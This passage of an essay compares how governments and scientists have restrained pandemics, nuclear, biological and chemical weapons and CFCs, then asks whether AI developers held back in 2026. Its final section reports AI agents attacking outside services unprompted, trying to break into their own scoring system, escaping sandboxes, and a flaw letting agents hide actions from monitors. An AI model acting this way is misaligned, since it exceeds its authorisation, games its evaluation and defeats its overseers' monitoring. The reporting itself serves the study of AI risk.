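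India's decision was hard to condemn when people were dying outside its hospitals for lack of oxygen, so promises made in calm times are a poor safeguard against shortages. A government that keeps its promise to foreigners while its own citizens die will probably lose office, and other governments know this when they decide how much to hoard.

The European Union did better after a poor first few weeks of the pandemic. Its members agreed in June 2020 to buy vaccines together and divided the doses by population, so small countries did not have to outbid Germany. They already had a common market, a court and an executive that could negotiate for all of them. But they did not cooperate in the same way with countries outside the union. In March 2021 Italy, with the European Commission's agreement, blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia.

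### The Pandemic Agreement

Countries also have to tell each other about new diseases, and the pandemic gave them reasons not to. When scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned travel from southern Africa within days. South Africa complained that it was being punished for its good science. Indonesia had raised a similar grievance in 2007, when it refused to share samples of bird flu virus, arguing that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. That dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which countries share influenza samples and manufacturers promise some of their products in return, but it covers only influenza.

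The World Health Assembly, the meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. In committee the day before, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against, and 11 abstained. The United States took no part, because President Trump had begun withdrawing it from the WHO in January. Under the agreement, countries should prepare for outbreaks and spread the ability to manufacture medicines. The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations, so it relies on governments to carry it out.

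Its central bargain resembles the one on influenza. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, and to donate at least half of that share. Negotiators could not agree on how this would work, so they left the details to an annex. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of supply before they hand over samples, and countries with large drug industries want rapid access to pathogens without terms that might deter companies.

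The World Health Assembly asked for the annex to the pandemic agreement by its meeting of May 2026. The agreement can't be signed until the assembly adopts the annex, and takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. Four years after the worst of the vaccine shortage, governments had accepted the principle of sharing but postponed the rules on who gives what to whom. This may be slow learning or evasion, but it happened while memories of the pandemic were fresh and negotiators had their best chance of agreeing.

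### From persons to states

People and governments both seem to cooperate most when one side's safety does not come at the other's expense. Like governments, the people in the shipwrecks mostly saved themselves, and governments readily shared some things, such as the results of drug trials. A government that wants a rival's help against a danger can therefore improve its chances of getting it by building up stocks and factories before an emergency, so that there are enough supplies for both.

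States, unlike individuals, must act through representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues had 630 students play the collective-risk game with a 90% chance of loss if a group missed its target. In one version, players elected representatives to decide for them, and could re-elect them or vote them out after each game. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who held back money. The group could still reach the target, but only if fairer representatives paid more. Real voters have other loyalties, and real leaders can lose an election for failing to prevent a disaster. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that negotiators will be as generous as the people they represent.

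The finding about group identity is the hardest to apply to states. The London passengers could see and hear that they were all in the same position. A finance minister reading about an outbreak on another continent has no such experience, and she already belongs to a strong national group that expects her loyalty. States also have no equivalent of a ship's captain. Even the modest improvement that Elinder and Erixson attribute to an order depended on someone with recognised authority to give it, and the WHO can only advise.

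States have some advantages over frightened strangers, though. They usually have more than eighteen minutes to act. They can write an agreement down, inspect each other and remember who broke the last one. Their leaders can also meet again after a failure, as the EU's members did between March and June 2020. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest using that time to find out where the danger begins, and the evidence from lifeboats suggests using it to make the means of protection less scarce. Neither requires governments to care about foreigners, but both have to start before the emergency, when the threat is least frightening and the spending looks wasteful.

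## What past control of dangerous technologies shows

Since 1945, governments have tried to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and gases that destroy the ozone layer, before they caused their worst harm. Biologists have also twice restrained their own work before anyone was hurt. We can compare these cases by asking who was in danger, what the parties agreed to, how they checked compliance, who cheated, and what happened.

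### The American offer of 1946

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States, which then had about nine atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

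The Soviet Union answered five days later with a proposal to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm without knowing whether Stalin was building a bomb, which he was. The commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

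A more generous offer would probably have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and wanted the weapon itself. But the plan was also one large bargain between governments that distrusted each other, and Jervis advises breaking such bargains into small steps.

### From the Cuban crisis to the end of New START

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments. In August 1963 they joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviets offered three, and the treaty left out underground tests. It ended most radioactive fallout, but the United States and the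 Soviet Union went on to explode more than a thousand bombs underground.

The Cuban missile crisis did not stop the arms race either. The world's stock of warheads more than doubled between 1962 and 1986. It began to fall only when relations between the American and Soviet governments improved, and they made some of the fastest cuts without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar promise eight days later. The promises covered thousands of warheads, and neither side could inspect the other's weapons.

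The two governments wanted more certainty about long-range weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements to find lessons for AI. Of the five, the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons let each side check the other most closely. Under the first START treaty, inspectors could arrive at short notice, and at certain sites they stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts settled disputes in private. New START, signed in 2010, relied on periodic visits and data exchanges, and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

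Verification broke down because of a dispute outside the treaty. Inspections had paused during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States later assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. American intelligence could still rule out a large violation without inspectors, but probably not a small one.

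New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) recounts that Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to observe the treaty's main limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. His statement describes an assurance game, in which each side is willing to keep to the limits if it expects the other to do so, but no inspectors check that either does.

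American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join, saying that the two largest powers should cut first. China has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have around 4,000 each, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. The Americans had a case. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, thinks negotiators designed the old limits for a very different world. But the American and Russian governments could have kept those limits while they argued about new ones. Without the old limits, experts told Reuters, each side could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years.

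In October 2026 Trump said he was discussing cuts with Russia and China, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). He met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

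The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80% since the mid-1980s, when it peaked at over 70,000, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). But the latest change is less reassuring, as estimates in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's table *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) show.

| Warheads worldwide | January 2025 | January 2026 |
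|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| of which deployed | 3,912 | 4,012 |
| Retired | 2,627 | 2,442 |
| Total | 12,241 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads fell by 54, while the number available for use rose by 131. SIPRI says the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, and it expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

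### Nine nuclear states

Cutting existing arsenals does not stop other countries from building their own. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate about giving them up. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

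The Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Sweden was already giving up its plans for a bomb when the treaty was new, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to drop theirs. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the treaty in 1991 as its government prepared to end apartheid. Still, the treaty gave governments that didn't want the bomb a way to reassure neighbours who might otherwise have built one.

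Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. For years they mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger inspection agreement, which countries may choose to sign. The agency showed one of the abilities that make institutions mature by correcting a weakness in its inspections while Iraq still had no bomb.

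Iran's case ended worse. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the IAEA cannot punish violations and can only report them to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in exchange for relief from the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran gradually stopped observing the limits, and the United States and Israel later bombed nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Other governments can compare this with North Korea, which tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and has not been bombed since.

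That quarrel dominated the conference that reviewed the treaty in April and May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its sites. After four weeks the president of the conference, Do Hung Viet, gave up on the draft without a vote. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, this was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed.

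The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove from the draft specific promises to rely less on their weapons and reduce their number. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the draft also lost its direct call for a successor to New START. Most other countries kept in a passage supporting the ban on all nuclear tests, despite American attempts to delete it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and the conference's failure releases no country from its obligations. But the countries without nuclear weapons are keeping their side of the bargain while disarmament, the other side, has made little progress lately. The next review will not take place until 2031.

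### Skill or luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, partly because leaders held back. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, all without using one. People who designed checks against false alarms also deserve some of the credit. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they were detecting nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes.

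Other escapes look more like luck. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov later said his colleagues, who were professional soldiers and not trained as engineers like him, might have passed the warning on.

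Petrov could not have launched anything himself, although popular accounts say that he saved the world. In 2006 the Russian mission to the UN said that no government would have considered nuclear retaliation on evidence from a single system. Russia has an interest in saying so, but radar operators would have had a chance to contradict the satellites. Petrov removed one step toward a retaliation that might not have happened anyway. That still mattered a good deal, because Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike and would have had only minutes to decide.

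The evidence is less clear about Vasili Arkhipov, the officer who is said to have prevented a nuclear torpedo launch during the Cuban crisis. The story that his captain ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was underwater comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, and some veterans of the mission have disputed it. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired around it. He feared that a captain might have dived at once and concluded that war had begun. The submariners also disagreed about whether they could fire without permission from Moscow. Both versions describe real danger, but historians cannot say how close anyone came to firing.

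Because the near misses are hard to judge, people often rely on the outcome, pointing out that 81 years have passed without nuclear war. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 44%. The table shows the chance at other rates.

| Yearly risk of nuclear use in war | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
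| 2% | 19% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is good evidence against a steady risk of 5% a year, but it cannot rule out 1%. Suppose someone in 1945 had thought yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is about 44% at the higher risk and 92% at the lower, so that person should still give the higher figure about one chance in three (44 / (44 + 92)). If the yearly risk is 1%, the next 81 years are more likely than not to include a nuclear war.

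The risk varied from year to year, which makes the record even harder to interpret. If the 1962 Cuban missile crisis carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and each of the other 80 years carried a 0.2% risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would be about 57%. The evidence can therefore fit one very dangerous year as well as it fits a steady, moderate risk.

A further difficulty is that survivors see only histories they survived. Imagine a thousand copies of the world that each face a 1% risk of nuclear war every year from 1945. By 2026, about 443 of them have had no nuclear war, and some people in those worlds credit their leaders' wisdom for the 81 years without one. If a nuclear war leaves only a tenth of a world's people alive, the 44% of worlds that avoided one contain about 89% of all living people. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the two figures are 92% and 99%.

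The clean record favours the lower risk by about two to one if we compare worlds, but it is almost no evidence if we compare what a person alive today should expect to see (99% against 89%). Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right. John Leslie imagined a prisoner whose firing squad of fifty marksmen all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence that the danger was low. The dispute matters most for wars that would kill nearly everyone. If India and Pakistan had exchanged a few bombs in 1999, almost everyone now alive would know about it, so the absence of such limited wars is stronger evidence.

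### A ban that nobody checked

Biological weapons are harder to detect than nuclear weapons because they can be made in a building that looks like a vaccine factory, while the material for nuclear weapons requires large plants that satellites can photograph. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, and 187 countries had joined when Wasil and colleagues made their comparison.

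The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. Since 1987 its members have been expected to report each year on their own laboratories and on disease outbreaks. The convention's support unit has three people. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the treaty's official documents, started a secret programme called Biopreparat the year after the treaty opened for signature. More than 50,000 people worked in the programme, which produced enormous quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some for intercontinental missiles.

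The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. A state that honoured the ban had no way to prove it, so Soviet officials who wanted the weapons could easily tell one another that everyone had them.

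Diplomats spent most of the 1990s designing an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. American officials objected that a country could still hide weapons work in undeclared laboratories, and that inspectors might learn companies' secrets. Both worries were reasonable, but inspections thorough enough to find a hidden weapons programme would also reveal much more about what companies do.

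### Chemical weapons and the limits of inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors, unlike the biological treaty. Members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The US chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because countries outside it would lose some of their trade in chemicals. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. The work finished more than a decade late, but governments had never before verifiably eliminated every declared stock of a weapon of mass destruction.

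The countries that gave up chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention valued them little. Troops with masks and suits can survive gas, and the countries with the largest stocks, Russia and the United States, also had nuclear weapons. A government fighting for survival against people without masks may value chemical weapons more. In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. In 2017 nerve gas killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

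By then it was widely known that Syria was cheating. But only the Security Council can order sanctions that all countries must apply, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed them. In 2021 the members of the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons on civilians. The treaty did some good in Syria, because the chemicals removed in 2014 could no longer be used in attacks. A fuller accounting of Syria's chemical weapons became possible only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

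Members also have a stronger tool: any of them can demand an inspection of another member at short notice. The target cannot refuse, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. When the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian soldiers, the OPCW called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and, as Wasil and colleagues note, carried out no official inspection.

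### The ozone layer

The most successful of these agreements is the Montreal Protocol, which controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether. Every country has since joined. The parties have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances the treaty covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

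The United States had unusually strong incentives to support the Montreal Protocol. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it long-run benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States cut its emissions alone, the estimated benefits were still about $1.4 trillion. The figures depend on assumptions about the distant future, but no plausible change to those assumptions would make the costs exceed the benefits. For the United States, this was the easy version of the arms race game, in which each side does better by holding back whatever the other does.

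Substitutes kept the cost of phasing out CFCs low. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted limits for years but supported them from 1986, when it expected to sell the replacements. Poorer countries had more reason to stay out of the Montreal Protocol, since they wanted cheap refrigerators and had done little of the damage to the ozone layer. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay their additional costs. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so factory owners gained little by moving to those countries.

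Governments report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, but anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases in the air, so violations are easier to detect than under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2018 scientists found that the level of CFC-11 had been falling more slowly than expected since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the new gas to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within about two years. Members can also tighten the cuts by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, so one unwilling government cannot block the change.

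### Restraint before any harm

Countries signed most of these treaties after people had seen gas attacks, burned cities and a hole in the ozone layer. Biologists have tried to act earlier. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 eleven prominent scientists, led by Paul Berg, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did.

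In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not live outside them. The US government turned this into rules for the scientists it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the dangers proved smaller than feared. The episode shows that experts can stop voluntarily when they are unsure, but not that they would have kept the rules if the burden had been greater than some months' delay. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat was then in its second year.

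Scientists are trying the same approach with a graver danger, mirror-image bacteria. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria both recognise their targets largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe.

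Nobody can make a mirror-image organism yet, and the scientists who warned against it thought it would take at least a decade. Some of them had been working towards it and stopped. Others in the field want to protect research on individual mirror-image molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists who gave the warning agree that such molecules are harmless in themselves, so the argument is about where research towards a mirror-image organism should stop, for instance before anyone builds a mirror-image version of the machinery that makes proteins.

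This puts Ćirković's proposal into practice and has the same drawback, since the warning could also guide a malicious reader. The scientists judged that the idea was already public and that open discussion would do more good. They have no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. This is a weakest-link problem, because a single laboratory could undo the restraint of all the others.

### Which conditions recur

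| What governments or scientists restrained | Cost of giving it up | How serious cheating came to light |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian long-range warheads | Low, while both kept enough to deter | No large violation found |
| The spread of nuclear weapons | High for a state that fears attack | A lost war in Iraq, exiles from Iran |
| Biological weapons | Low for Nixon, high in Soviet eyes | Defectors |
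| Chemical weapons | Low for most, high for Syria's rulers | Attacks on civilians |
| CFCs | Low once substitutes existed | Measurements of the air |
| Early gene splicing | Some months' delay | None known |

Control worked best where the parties lost little by giving the technology up. Wasil and colleagues put more weight on verification, which they call essential, and the contrast between the biological and chemical treaties supports them. But the 1991 cuts had no verification, and the ozone treaty succeeded with fairly weak reporting by governments. Governments also accept inspectors most readily when they have already decided not to cheat, so some of the success of inspected treaties comes from that decision rather than from the inspections. Verification seems to matter most when a government is willing to hold back but fears that its rival won't.

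In each of the worst cases, exiles, defectors, soldiers or chemists with air samples made the first discovery, not inspectors. In Iran and Iraq, inspectors then established what had happened. A control system therefore benefits a lot from protecting people who report their own government or employer, and this protection costs far less than keeping inspectors permanently at every site.

Detecting a violation is often easier than punishing it. The Security Council could not act against Syria because Russia had a veto. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members decide everything by consensus, so Russia has been able to obstruct updates to the lists of controlled goods, and the other members have no formal way to expel it. Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto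 punishment helped defeat his plan in 1946, but it addressed this weakness. Members of the ozone treaty could apply its trade restrictions at their own borders, without the Security Council.

Limits that require little sacrifice at first can also become harder to accept later. The United States and Russia could accept a limit of 1,550 warheads while they had few fears about China and were not on opposite sides of a war in Ukraine. Mirror-image bacteria are easy to renounce now because nobody has one, no company sells anything made with them and no army has asked for them. Limits are therefore easiest to agree on before a technology works, though governments then have the least evidence that they need any.

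## Whether competing AI developers hold back when danger becomes visible

Like the gene-splicing biologists, some AI developers promised restraint before anyone had been hurt. By 2026 their technology worked, customers were paying for it, and AI agents had broken into real companies' computers. The year therefore shows how developers behave when they have something to lose by holding back.

We can judge a developer's restraint by three conditions. The developer should give up something it wants, such as a release or a training run. The restraint should last long enough to matter in a race where the leaders are only months apart. And rivals should not simply take the developer's place, because then the danger only moves to another company. A developer can fail this last condition in good faith, since it doesn't control its rivals.

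People who think humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom would expect developers to carry on until something goes badly wrong. Bostrom's argument suggests that voluntary restraint will fail if even one capable developer refuses to take part. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect accidents to lead to repairs and better rules. If incentives matter most, we should expect companies to hold back almost only when doing so protects them or requires little sacrifice.

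### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei doubted that humanity's institutions were mature enough to handle powerful AI. Yet he called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argued, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He wanted limited rules for now, but thought much stronger action might be justified later, given better evidence of an imminent and specific danger.

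The next month Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for its models. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This resembles the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead will seldom pause in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in the model. Anthropic's reasoning had some merit, because pausing alone might have let a less careful company take the lead. But the old pledge was useful only if Anthropic kept it when doing so became difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it before any of the year's serious incidents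 were known.

### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Nobody had told the agents to attack these targets, and they also tried to get into the system marking their performance. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

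OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. The company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one at a time under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. When OpenAI announced these steps on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

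The company says these measures caused "great cost and delays", but gives no total. It estimates that the new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work it monitors. If the monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring is a lasting expense, so it is probably a better sign of changed habits than a two-week pause. But Fortune notes that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers all continued.

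Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Neither company fell far behind the other because both were making repairs at about the same time. They had not agreed to slow down together, but their accidents slowed them both for a few weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic had self-interested reasons to pause, as an airline does when it grounds its planes after a crash. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. The pauses show that developers will interrupt their work to fix a visible fault of their own, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer would hold back from a danger it expects mostly to harm other people.

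### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's repairs soon failed. On 20 September, one of its research models gained limited internet access during training. The company contained the incident and paused both training of its most capable models and most other uses in which those models could operate tools.

OpenAI's pause in training frontier models ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

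Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. By late October the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. So the September pause was a response to a pattern of behaviour, and OpenAI was the main judge of when it was safe to resume.

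In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at reporting what it had done. The company gave up a product in the middle of a fundraising round. But customers don't want an assistant that oversteps its instructions, so a careful company that wasn't concerned about catastrophe might have made the same decision.

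The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, less than two months later and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely for business customers. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both the new Astra and a cheaper companion model, Sol, "critical" for hacking, its highest danger level. Astra was also its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests.

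In August, the possibility of a "critical" rating helped to slow OpenAI's training. By November, the company was selling two models with that rating, one of them as its assistant for everyday work. If the safeguards are as good as OpenAI thinks, the safety framework is working as intended, because the rating triggers protections and the product can then go on sale. If they are not, the framework has made a dangerous release look routine, and customers cannot easily tell which is the case.

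### Amodei changes his mind

Amodei's position changed during the same months. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a large group of AI systems could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

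He still thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, and he says studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

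This is only partly a reversal. In January he had said that stronger evidence might justify stronger action, and some emerged over the summer. In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He did have to change his answer to the problem of rivals, and he proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The last step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, which he expects to be much harder.

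The order of the steps makes sense if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it knew its rivals had done so. Evaluators could confirm whether they had. Amodei points out that bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But the evaluators would have to be discreet, because revealing each company's progress could make the race more dangerous.

Some of the pressure came from employees of AI companies, who had published an open letter in July. Amodei's essay links to a website called Pacing the Frontier when it introduces the plan. A company that ignores its employees risks losing them, and they are expensive to replace and a rival will usually hire them. Amodei describes using this deliberately, by asking people who join Anthropic because of some safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much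 more interested in the practice.

### What the other companies said and did

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but would not have prevented the July attack, which came from agents that no customer had used.

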